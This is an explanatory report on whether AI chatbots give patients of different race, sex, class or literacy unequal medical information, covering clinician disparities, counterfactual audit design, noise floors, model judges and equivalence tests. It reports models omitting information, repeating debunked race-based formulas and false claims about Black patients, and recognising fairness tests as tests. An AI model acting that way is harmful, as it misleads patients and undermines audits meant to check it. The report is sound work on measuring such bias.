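# Does the quality of medical information from AI depend on who the patient is?

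## The question, and what is known about unequal information from clinicians

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other widely used chatbots run on large language models, which are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and use them to produce replies. People ask these chatbots medical questions, such as what a lab result means, whether a rash needs a doctor, or how to take a new drug. The reply depends on the exact wording of the question and on the rest of the conversation, which often includes clues to who is asking. So two people with the same medical problem can get different replies. Researchers have begun to measure whether some people get worse replies than others, and how much worse.

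Many people ask AI about their health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. The number was 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. In the United States, the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% two years earlier. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% ever do so. A quarter of adults had used a chatbot to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor.

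The two surveys disagree somewhat about who these users are. Pew found that use rises with education, from 23% of people with a high-school education or less to 44% of college graduates. KFF found that about three in ten people use chatbots for health across education and income groups. Pew counted anyone who ever uses a chatbot for health, while KFF counted monthly users, which may explain part of the difference.

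Clinicians use AI too, and some of what it writes reaches patients who have never opened a chatbot. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), from the American Medical Association, 72% of physicians reported at least one AI application in their practice. Some 30% used AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 18% for translation. (The survey covers AI in general, so not every one of these tools is a language model.)

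### What makes an answer worse

The factual quality of a medical answer has three parts. Accuracy is whether its claims are true. Completeness is how fully it covers what the patient needs to know. Actionability is whether it explains what the patient should do next, and when. Each part needs its own score because an answer can do well on one and badly on another. Readability, or how easy the text is to read, is a separate property. Researchers usually estimate it from word and sentence length, so a very readable answer can still be false or contain little information.

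A recommendation shift is a change in the advised care (how urgently to seek help, which tests, which treatment) when only the description of the patient changes. Detecting one requires comparing at least two answers to the same case. Two answers can recommend the same care and still differ greatly in what they explain.

Medical answers can be free of factual errors and still differ in completeness. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored chatbot answers to 60 low-risk health questions, using a reference checklist for each question. Answers lost marks for missing medical substance but not for plain wording. Two medically trained annotators checked 230 of the answers and found no factual errors, although the answers differed in how much they left out. An audit of accuracy alone would have given all 230 full marks.

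In an invented example to illustrate the arithmetic, two 47-year-olds without symptoms ask a chatbot whether they need a test for bowel cancer. The checklist follows the 2021 recommendation of the US Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel that issues public guidance on screening.

| Checklist item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Screening starts at 45, even for people who feel well | yes | yes |
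| 2. Routine screening continues to age 75 | yes | yes |
| 3. From 76 to 85 it is an individual decision | no | no |
| 4. A home stool test every year is one option | yes | yes |
| 5. A colonoscopy every ten years is another | yes | yes |
| 6. An abnormal stool test needs a colonoscopy to follow it up | yes | no |
| 7. Earlier polyps, inflammatory bowel disease or an inherited cancer syndrome call for a different plan | yes | no |
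| 8. Bleeding or other symptoms need a doctor's assessment, not routine screening | yes | no |

Neither answer contains a false statement, so both score full marks for accuracy. For completeness, A scores seven out of eight (88%) and B scores four (50%). Items 4, 5, 6 and 8 are instructions. A includes all four and B includes two, so B is also less actionable. B is shorter and probably more readable. Both answers recommend screening now, so there is no recommendation shift. If B had advised waiting until 50, that would have been both a recommendation shift and a factual error according to the guideline.

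A raw count is limited because it treats all items as equal. Item 3 will not matter to a 47-year-old for almost three decades, but item 6 could matter within the month if the stool test is abnormal and the person assumes that one such result can wait until next year. A good audit therefore reports which items were omitted as well as how many.

The person reading answer B is unlikely to notice any of this. In the KFF poll, 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true. Omissions should be harder to notice than false statements, because nothing on the screen is wrong.

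### When answers should differ

Giving everyone the same answer would be a bad goal. A pregnant woman who asks about ibuprofen for a headache needs a warning that a man does not, because US regulators advise against taking it from about the 20th week of pregnancy. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a one-time ultrasound for aortic aneurysm to men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked, but considers the evidence insufficient for women of the same age who have smoked. A reader who does not know the word "hypertension" is better off with "high blood pressure".

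The usual standard for judging which differences in human care are unjustified comes from *Unequal Treatment*, a report the Institute of Medicine published in 2003 at the request of Congress. It defines a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that remains after accounting for access, clinical need, patients' preferences and the appropriateness of the treatment. This definition applies fairly well to chatbots. A difference between two answers is justified if a clinical fact about the patient or the patient's own informed wish calls for it, and unjustified otherwise.

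The 2003 committee counted only informed preferences, meaning those based on a full and accurate understanding of the options. It warned that a poorly informed preference may itself be a source of disparity. Someone who types a short, misspelt question has not, by doing so, chosen a short answer that leaves out the warnings.

Race is the hardest trait to classify. Racial groups differ somewhat in their average response to certain drugs, and the committee discussed enalapril, a heart failure drug. But it attributed such differences to how genetic variants are distributed across populations, and judged them small compared with the benefit everyone gets from most treatments. It also noted that most documented gaps concerned treatments that work equally well across groups. Race itself will therefore seldom be a good reason to leave something out of an answer.

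Rewording an answer or adding to it is generally easier to defend than removing a fact. If the 47-year-old mentions having no insurance, it is sensible to add a sentence on where to get a free stool test. Dropping colonoscopy from the list of options would be unjustified, even if kindly meant. The National Academies' *Ending Unequal Treatment* (2024), the follow-up to the 2003 volume, similarly preferred "inequitable" to "unequal" because people may need different support to reach similar health.

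### Unequal care from human clinicians

The health system that chatbots are joining already treats patients differently. The 2003 committee found that minority patients in the United States tended to receive lower-quality care even when researchers accounted for insurance and income. Adjusting for social and economic position usually shrank the gaps, and in a few cases removed them, but most studies still found a gap. Black patients were less likely to get bypass surgery, kidney transplants and antiretroviral drugs for HIV. They were more likely to undergo some undesirable procedures, such as amputation, which Black Medicare patients underwent at 3.6 times the rate of White ones. The gaps persisted in studies that judged each case against clinical criteria, so overuse of care by White patients did not explain them.

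Twenty years later, the National Academies found no sustained narrowing of the disparities. The gap in life expectancy between White and Black Americans, which reflects much besides medical care, was 4.8 years in 2003 (77.2 versus 72.4) and 4.7 years in 2022 (77.5 versus 72.8). Health systems widely adopted training against implicit bias during that time, but there is limited evidence that it changed how clinicians behave.

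One mechanism in the 2003 volume needs no prejudice at all. A doctor who judges how ill someone is combines what the patient conveys with what the doctor already expects of such patients. In the simplest version the estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × (what the patient conveys) + (1 − w) × (what the doctor expects)

The less clearly the doctor can read the patient, the smaller w becomes. In a made-up example, two patients each have a true severity of 8 out of 10, and the doctor expects a 5 from both. If the doctor follows one patient easily, with w at 0.8, the estimate is 7.4. If the doctor struggles to follow the other, with w at 0.5, the estimate is 6.5, so the patient who was harder to understand looks less sick even though both are equally ill. Different expectations for different groups would widen the gap.

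### How much doctors tell different patients

Most of the evidence so far concerns treatment. What doctors say to patients is closer to what a chatbot does, but there is less research on it and the results are less clear.

*The social gradient in doctor-patient communication* (Verlinde, De Laender and colleagues, 2012) reviewed twenty studies and meta-analyses and found that doctors mostly told better-educated and better-off patients more. A meta-analysis by Hall and colleagues found that patients of higher social class received more information and more communication overall. In a study of 2,538 primary-care patients, doctors spent a smaller share of the visit on less-educated patients' questions and on finding out what those patients knew. They also gave them fewer screening tests, but these patients were just as satisfied as the others.

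There are exceptions. In one survey, people with low incomes reported more discussion of smoking with their doctors, while people with high incomes reported more discussion of diet and exercise. In another, patients of lower social position were more likely to have discussed cancer screening. Verlinde and colleagues did not pool the results because the studies measured too many different things, so their review supports a direction for the gap but does not estimate its overall size.

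In recordings of 115 paediatric consultations, more-educated parents asked more questions and voiced more opinions, and doctors gave them more information. How parents talked accounted for more of the doctors' behaviour than the parents' personal characteristics did. Part of the class gap therefore arises from how people talk to doctors, which complicates calling it "bias". The gap is still harmful, because the children of quieter parents need the same information.

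The effect of a patient's manner can also depend on the patient's race or class. *Patient-Provider Communication*, Cooper and Roter's paper in the 2003 volume, describes an experiment by Krupat and colleagues in which physicians watched randomly assigned videotapes of women seeking care for breast cancer. When a Black patient or a patient of low social position behaved assertively, physicians were more likely to order full tumour staging, the tests that show how far a cancer has spread. Assertiveness made no such difference for White or upper-class patients, who apparently did not need to be assertive to get the tests.

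The most cited numbers on race come from *Patient Race/Ethnicity and Quality of Patient–Physician Communication During Medical Visits* (Johnson et al., 2004), which used audiotapes and questionnaires to compare the visits of 458 Black and White patients of 61 physicians around Baltimore and Washington. Physicians were 23% more verbally dominant with Black patients than with White patients, meaning they talked more relative to the patient, and their communication was 33% less patient-centred.

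*Parent Race and Communication During Elective Pediatric Surgery Consultations* (Lowe, Beach and colleagues, 2025), a newer study of 153 visits with 22 clinicians, only partly supports the earlier findings. Clinicians made 1.8 statements for every statement by a Black parent and 1.4 for every statement by a White parent, and the difference remained after adjusting for insurance and education. But the visits were about equally long (17.2 and 18.0 minutes), patient-centredness did not differ, and much of the difference in the ratio seemed to come from Black parents saying less.

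These findings don't measure how much information patients receive, because a doctor can dominate a conversation and still cover everything on a checklist, or listen well and leave half of it out. *What Do Placebo and Nocebo Effects Have to Do With Health Equity?*, a 2021 review, is more relevant because it reports that Black patients receive less information than White patients and ask fewer questions. Still, research on clinicians has rarely scored completeness the way audits of chatbots now do.

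Patients' own ratings cannot fill this gap either. *Racial and ethnic disparities in perceived health and barriers to care* (2026) found that, among US adults with hip osteoarthritis, 69.5% of Black patients and 62.9% of White patients said health advice was always easy to understand. Yet 20.0% of Black patients, compared with 7.8% of White patients, felt at least sometimes that they were getting less respect than other people. Advice may be easy to understand because the doctor explained it well or because the doctor gave little of it, and a survey item like this cannot distinguish between the two.

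### False beliefs and pain

Pain has no objective marker, so treatment depends heavily on whether the clinician believes the patient. Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave 222 White medical students and residents a list of statements about biological differences between Black and White people, some of them false, such as the claim that Black people have thicker skin. Half of the trainees endorsed at least one false statement. They also read two short written cases, one about a Black patient and one about a White patient. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), trainees who held the false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain lower and made less accurate treatment recommendations. Trainees who rejected these beliefs showed no such bias in treatment.

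The study links a gap in judgement to belief in specific false statements, which a language model could also have learned from its training text. The study is limited because its participants were trainees assessing written cases, and it shows only a correlation between belief and treatment.

The evidence on sex is less consistent. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department cohort in which women and men reported similar pain, but 60% of women received any pain relief, compared with 67% of men, and 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. Other studies of sex and pain have had mixed results.

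### Health literacy and language

Health literacy is a person's ability to find, understand and use health information. The main US measurement is still the 2003 National Assessment of Adult Literacy, in which more than 19,000 people worked through tasks with real materials such as appointment slips and drug labels. In *The Health Literacy of America's Adults*, Kutner and colleagues (2006) placed 12% at the "proficient" level, 53% at "intermediate", 22% at "basic" and 14% at "below basic". The lowest level included 9% of White adults, 24% of Black adults, 41% of Hispanic adults and about half of those who had not finished high school. Sørensen and colleagues (2015) surveyed people in eight European countries and found limited health literacy in 47% of respondents. They asked people how hard they found various tasks instead of testing them, so their figure is not comparable with the US ones.

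If over a third of adults are at the basic level or below, much of the public will struggle to understand an answer in dense clinical prose, however complete it is. The same people are most at risk if simpler answers turn out to contain less information. Because literacy levels differ across groups, a model that gives less informative answers to less literate wording will probably give them more often to Black and Hispanic users, even when race is never mentioned.

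Language barriers measurably harm patients. The 2003 committee counted nearly 14 million Americans who were not proficient in English, and reported that as many as one in five Spanish-speaking Latinos had not sought medical care because of language. The best-known figures on harm inside hospitals come from Divi and colleagues (2007), who compared reports of adverse events at six US hospitals. Of the events involving patients with limited English, 49.1% caused some physical harm, compared with 29.5% for English speakers. Communication errors were also more common among the causes. These figures are shares of the events that staff reported, not rates per patient. If staff missed minor events more often when they did not share a language with the patient, the comparison would overstate the difference.

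### What a fair comparison with AI needs

Clinicians also give patients unequal information, so a gap in a chatbot's answers does not by itself show that patients would have been better served by a doctor. But if a model omits the follow-up colonoscopy for some users, that difference is unjustified even if the average physician does worse.

Findings about clinicians and models are hard to compare, mainly because the studies use different measures. Studies of clinicians count utterances, minutes, procedures and patients' ratings, while studies of models count checklist items and changed recommendations. A 33% drop in patient-centred talk can't be compared directly with three missing checklist items out of eight. Studies of recorded visits also compare real people who differ in many ways at once, while a test of a model can hold the medical case fixed and change a single detail. Among the studies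 of clinicians, only experiments with fixed cases, like those of Krupat and Hoffman, come close to that. A like-for-like comparison would give physicians and models the same written cases, with the same changes, and score their answers on the same checklist. A few researchers have started to test both on the same cases.

What the patient would have had otherwise also matters. In an earlier KFF poll, from March 2026, 19% of people who used AI for health information cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% cited the lack of a regular provider or of an appointment. Their alternative may be a search engine, or nothing. An incomplete answer could still leave them better off than before, but worse off than another user of the same chatbot.

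One of the studies in the review by Verlinde and colleagues found that richer and poorer patients heard different things about cancer screening because they saw different doctors, while the same doctor talked differently about it to patients with more and less schooling. A single chatbot for everyone would remove the differences between doctors and leave only differences in how it treats its own users. Young and Matthews warn that a bias in a widely used model would recur in every encounter, without the variation between clinicians that helps people notice when one of them is biased.

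In practice, some sorting of patients remains. When OpenAI launched its health feature in July 2026, it gave users on the free plan one model and paying users a stronger one, which the company described as its best yet for health.

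## How an audit compares answers, and how much answers vary by chance

Researchers test whether a patient's identity changes a model's advice by giving the model the same medical case several times and changing only the details about the patient. This design is called a counterfactual audit, and it comes from research on hiring. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers called back applicants with Black-sounding names less often than applicants with White-sounding names when their résumés were otherwise identical. A language model is easier to audit than an employer because it will answer the same question hundreds of times. But its answer may vary each time, so two different answers do not by themselves show that the patient's race mattered.

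### Building the comparison

The auditor first needs vignettes (short written patient cases) in which identity should make no difference to the advice. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduced a test system called FairMedAgent and specified in advance which differences they would accept. A patient with limited English may reasonably get an earlier follow-up appointment, so they did not count that as bias. They did not accept differences in pain relief based on insurance, because an audit should catch weaker painkillers being recommended to patients with worse insurance.

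Next the auditor chooses how to convey identity. The prompt can state the patient's race or sex (stated identity) or imply it through a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation (implied identity). Everything else has to stay the same, including details that look trivial. An early version of FairMedAgent added the words "with limited English proficiency" only for some patients, which also made their prompts longer. The corrected version labels every patient as having either "full English" or "limited English".

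The team also wrote three control prompts. One repeats the original exactly, another adds an irrelevant detail such as eye colour, and a third uses an invented nationality to check whether any rare word in that position changes the answer. They count an identity effect as credible only to the extent that it exceeds the largest control effect.

Small mistakes in comparing answers can produce a gap that isn't real. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found such a gap in their own data on job applications. Because of how they had scheduled one set of prompts, Black names appeared more often on weaker applications, and their raw ratings were 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

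The auditor then runs every version several times, each in a fresh conversation, and scores the answers. The score may be a yes or no (did the model advise going to hospital?) or a count of checklist items, as in the MIRA benchmark. Often there is no single correct answer to score against. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of decisions by AI agents, experts agreed on 67% of the labels for medical triage, compared with 92% for lending. Comparing the answers two patients receive avoids this problem, but it can't show which patient got the better advice.

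The auditor compares answers within each case, then averages the differences across cases. The number of cases matters more than the number of prompts. An auditor who ran sixteen cases a thousand times each would learn a lot about those sixteen but very little about other cases.

Finally, the auditor has to allow for chance. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty comparisons will look significant even if the model treats everyone alike. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their pain audit, so about 69 could have come out significant by chance. Two common corrections are the Holm procedure, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. *AgentFairBench* also warns that the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of many groups will be larger than the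 gap between any two groups picked beforehand, even when all the differences are due to chance.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Language models normally choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different advice. The noise floor is how often that happens. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured it with sixteen invented cases. In each, an AI agent worked through a hospital visit, from triage and tests to prescribing and notes, and the researchers recorded six yes/no decisions. They ran each case ten times with an identical prompt and compared every pair of runs, 45 for each decision in each case. Their main model, which the service identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, made different decisions in 374 of 4,320 pairs, or 8.7%.

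They repeated the test on five more models. The table gives the percentage of identical-prompt pairs in which the decision differed.

| Decision | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 4B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 2.2 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Any opioid | 2.5 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 11.1 |
| Referral | 7.5 | 3.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.4 |
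| High urgency | 7.6 | 6.7 | 43.9 | 26.5 | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| Hospital admission | 14.2 | 4.2 | 22.1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 31.3 |
| Caution over controlled drugs | 17.9 | 20.0 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 10.4 | 18.1 |
| All six | 8.7 | 6.7 | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 23.7 |

Two coin tosses differ half the time, so Llama's urgency decisions, which differed 43.9% of the time, were close to random on these cases. The rates also vary so much that a single overall noise floor is of little use. If an audit of Haiku found that 15% of decisions changed with the patient's race, that would be about the rate expected by chance for hospital admission, but roughly seven times the chance rate for intensive care.

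The individual rates are imprecise because there were only sixteen cases. For example, the 95% interval for Haiku's admission decisions runs from 5.1% to 24.2%. The rates for controlled drugs may be high because the prompt asked for "caution" without defining it. Neither a model's developer nor its disclosed size predicted its floor. The two smallest models, Qwen3 and Phi-3, had the lowest and highest floors.

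A small pilot shows how easily noise can pass for bias. Across four cases and six decisions, changing the patient from a privately insured White man to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. That looks alarming until one learns that repeating the original patient changed 5 of 24. (Even this comparison was flawed. The model had declined one of the original prompts, and the researchers had reworded it.)

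Setting a model's "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most likely next word, which should remove the randomness from its answers. This eliminated all disagreement in three of the four models that the team ran on its own computer, and most of it in the fourth. With a model hosted by an outside company, answers still differed in 2.3% of pairs. Earlier research traced this kind of variation to tiny rounding differences, which depend on what other requests the servers are processing at the same time.

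Testing at temperature zero also tests a different system from the one patients use, if the released chatbot's answers vary randomly. Suppose a chatbot sends one patient to hospital 49% of the time and another 51% of the time. At temperature zero, it could never send the first patient and always send the second, because the model always gives its more likely answer. If the rates were 10% and 40%, the gap could disappear, because "no" is the more likely answer for both patients. Taking the majority of five runs has a similar drawback, and it lowered Haiku's floor only from 8.7% to 5.3%.

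### Why the flip rate hides real differences

Many audits report the flip rate, the share of paired answers that differ between two versions of a case. Comparing the flip rate with the noise floor is a much less sensitive test than it seems.

Suppose a model tells patient A to go to hospital with probability p, and patient B with probability q. The auditor runs each version once. The answers differ if A gets a yes and B a no, which has probability p(1 − q), or if A gets a no and B a yes, which has probability q(1 − p). So:

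expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs for patient A alone differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs for patient B alone with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of the two is:

average noise floor = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

flip rate − average noise floor = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

The flip rate therefore exceeds the average floor by only the square of the real difference in advice, which is tiny when the difference is small. Suppose the chance of being told to go to hospital is p = 0.30 for patients like A and q = 0.40 for patients like B. The floor is 0.42 for A and 0.48 for B, so the average is 0.45. The flip rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.46. Ten more out of every 100 patients are told to go to hospital if they are like B, yet the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average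 floor.

Measuring the floor for only one of the two patients makes the problem worse. An auditor who used only B's floor of 0.48 would find that the flip rate was below it and might conclude that the model was fair.

The auditor can fix this by recording the direction of each change. In 1,000 pairs with these probabilities, about 280 would have a yes for B and a no for A, and about 180 would have the reverse. The flip rate adds these numbers to get 460 in 1,000, while a signed difference subtracts them to get 100 in 1,000, which is the ten-point gap. McNemar's test checks whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain, since each changed pair would be equally likely to go either way if identity had no effect. Similarly, for completeness, the auditor subtracts A's checklist score from B's and keeps the sign.

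If every case behaved like this one, an auditor would need about 360 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the gap with signed differences, according to standard sample-size formulas. With the flip rate, the auditor would need more than 19,000 cases, even if they already knew the noise floor exactly.

Signed tests still need many cases. In simulations by Bellibatlu and colleagues, with one run per version and a ten-point shift in every case, the test detected the shift 0.4% of the time with 16 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. Opposite effects can also cancel out. When they shifted half the cases up by ten points and half down, the test detected a difference only 5% of the time with 300 cases, no more than the false-alarm rate it allows. A model that over-treats a group for one condition and under-treats it for another could therefore pass. To catch this, an auditor needs to run each case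 several times for both patients and estimate the effect case by case.

### Different cues for the same group

*AgentFairBench* notes that the racial signal of a first name varies from name to name and overlaps with social class. If an audit uses only one name per group, any effect specific to that name will look like a group effect. Using several names per group solves this problem, but it doesn't show whether a name is a good stand-in for a patient's identity.

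Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of that question in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary and legal advice. The health questions described symptoms and asked whether to seek care. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation, or a rewrite of the question in African American Vernacular English, a dialect many Black Americans speak.

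The type of cue mattered more than the group. For a given cue, the models' shifts for Black and White users were almost the same across prompts (a correlation of 0.98). For the same group signalled in different ways, the correlation was 0.66. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue indicated an advantage for Black users while another clearly indicated a disadvantage. An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time. (The majority is only a yardstick here, and it could itself be wrong.)

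Part of the reason is that models often fail to infer race from indirect cues. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list used, and 10% of the time from dialect. An audit that uses names and finds no racial bias may therefore only show that the model did not detect the user's race.

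By contrast, OLMo-2, a smaller open model, never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of either other model. The wording itself changed its answers. This makes little difference to patients, who get the changed advice whether or not the model infers their race, but it makes the problem harder to fix, because telling the model to ignore race might not help.

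### Rating, ranking and the order of the list

The form of the question can also matter. In an earlier study of charitable aid, Lukk found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurred in other settings. They sent five models 40,726 requests, mostly about hiring, lending and emergency triage, using 40 names across eight groups. The models rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes/no decision about it, or ranked four cases.

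None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal did not appear. However, being listed first measurably raised a case's rank, by 0.11 of a position. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on ranking, but the data were not sufficient to establish that it was larger.

Another weakness of side-by-side tests is that a tie is no evidence of equal treatment by race. When the four cases were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked to say in their own words what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also gave ties when the only difference was a hobby. To get usable rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed cases of different quality and rotated the names among them. The models then recognised a fairness test only 2% of the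 time.

### When another model scores the answers

Reading thousands of medical answers is slow and expensive, so many researchers use a second language model as the judge. Some of its errors don't affect the comparison between patients. For example, if the judge scores every answer too low by the same amount, the error cancels out when the auditor subtracts one patient's score from the other's.

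Scoring errors that depend on an answer's style do not average out. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reviews evidence that model judges score longer answers higher regardless of quality and avoid the ends of the scale. If a chatbot writes more briefly to some patients, the preference for length could make those answers seem worse when they are only shorter. Avoiding the ends of the scale could make a real difference in quality look smaller than it is.

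Completeness seems especially hard to judge. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three model judges with clinicians on two sets of answers to patients' questions. The judges scored a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one between 49% and 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even when judge and clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. The best judge was GPT-5 Mini, and stronger models may do better.

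Whether an audit finds a gap can depend on the choice of judge. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches telling patients their diagnosis, then had both models rate the speeches for empathy. GPT-4o rated the speeches to children and older adults as more empathetic than those to middle-aged patients. Claude's ratings of the same speeches showed no significant age effect.

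*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) says that a model used as a judge may overlook errors that its own model family tends to make. It also reports worse judging in Kinyarwanda than in English, which is a serious problem for audits that compare languages. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that adding one sample answer to the judge's instructions shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

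An audit can still use model judges. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites high agreement between model judges and humans on the narrower task of summarising clinical records, but also a study in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It recommends checking the judge against physicians separately for each criterion, because a judge that is reliable on accuracy may not be reliable on safety. An audit of unequal answers should also do this separately for each patient group.

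### What "no significant difference" means

A result is "not significant" when chance alone could plausibly have produced it. The model may treat patients equally, or the audit may have been too small to detect a difference. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) considered it a far greater problem to misread such results as showing no difference than to make too much of a significant but trivial one.

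An equivalence test addresses this by requiring evidence that any gap is too small to matter. The auditor first sets a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, and assumes the true gap is at least that large. The data support equal treatment only if they rule out that assumption. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the gap has to lie entirely inside the margin.

Suppose the margin for advice to go to hospital is three percentage points. A small audit finds a gap of four points, with an interval from −4 to 12. The gap is not significant, but the result isn't evidence of equality, because a 12-point gap remains possible. A very large audit finds a gap of one point, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6. That gap is significant but passes, because the whole interval is within the margin. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests to regulators because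 they place the burden of proof on the company and don't penalise it for trivial gaps that only huge datasets can reveal.

The precision of Vohra and Ravikiran's triage results depended heavily on the measure. On the five-point rating scale, the difference between Black and White names was 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.021, so any gap is probably very small. The ranking test was far less precise. It could reliably detect only effects of 0.232 rank positions or more, over three times the 0.067 reported in Lukk's aid study, so it could have missed a gap the size of Lukk's.

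They also checked their method by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero. This check is useful for any audit that reports no bias because it shows how large a bias the audit would have missed.

The auditor should justify the margin and set it before seeing the data. A three-point gap between groups in how often patients are told to go to hospital may be tolerable for a sore throat but not for a possible stroke. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) notes that a margin calculated from the results can only show which effects the data exclude, not that the remaining effects are too small to matter.

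A finding of equivalence can also become outdated, because companies update hosted models without changing the models' names. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), researchers ran an audit of investment decisions on a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and again a year later. They could rule out a change larger than 0.20 standard deviations in five of nine group comparisons, but could not rule out a change larger than 0.10 in any of them.

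## False medical beliefs about race and sex inside the models

An audit that changes the patient's identity can only find errors that depend on that identity. Other errors are in the medical content itself and reach everyone who asks. Suppose a chatbot explains a kidney test with a formula that overstates how well Black patients' kidneys work. A patient, a nurse and a medical student would all get the same wrong explanation, so comparing their answers would show no gap.

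### Two equations that adjusted for race

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a muscle waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. They use an equation to convert a patient's creatinine, age and sex into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the underlying studies, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than White participants whose kidneys worked equally well, and many doctors attributed this to muscle mass.

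In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, the two versions are:

2009: eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if Black)

2021: eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4, the 2009 equation gives an eGFR of 63 if he is Black and 54 if he isn't, while the 2021 equation gives 58 either way. Doctors usually diagnose chronic kidney disease when eGFR stays below 60 for three months, so a Black man who got the outdated calculation from a chatbot could wrongly rule it out.

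The multiplier applied a group average to every member of the group, using race, a social category, as a stand-in for biology. According to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*, which describes reforms at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, the multiplier contributed to underdiagnosis and undertreatment of kidney disease in Black patients, including when doctors considered them for transplants. Dropping it changed the classification of one in three Black patients there.

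The lung adjustment worked differently but also made sick Black patients look healthier. A patient blows into a spirometer, and the doctor compares the volume of air with the volume predicted for someone of that age, sex and height. Older equations predicted lower volumes for Black patients. Suppose a Black woman blows 3.4 litres and the prediction without race is 4.5 litres. She reaches 76% of it, below the traditional cut-off of 80%. Lower the prediction by 12% and the same breath becomes 86%, which looks normal. The American Thoracic Society rejected the practice in 2023. (A lower score can also count against a patient, for example when a surgeon is deciding whether someone could cope with losing part of a lung.)

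### Whether models repeat the old equations

*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude with nine questions. Four physicians based the questions on abandoned formulas and the false beliefs that Hoffman and colleagues had found among medical trainees. Each model answered each question five times, and two physicians checked every answer for debunked claims about race.

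All four models made false medical claims about race in at least some runs. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes included race in the eGFR calculation and justified it with false statements about Black people's muscle mass. They did so even when the question didn't mention race, so an auditor who only compared Black and White versions of a prompt could have missed the problem. For lung capacity, race-based answers appeared only when the question mentioned a Black patient.

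The models did better on some other topics. GPT-4 correctly denied any racial difference in pain threshold in all five runs, and all four models rejected the idea that White people have larger brains. But every model gave false information about skin thickness. Omiye and colleagues were looking for any harmful answer, and five runs per question are too few to estimate how often users would have seen one.

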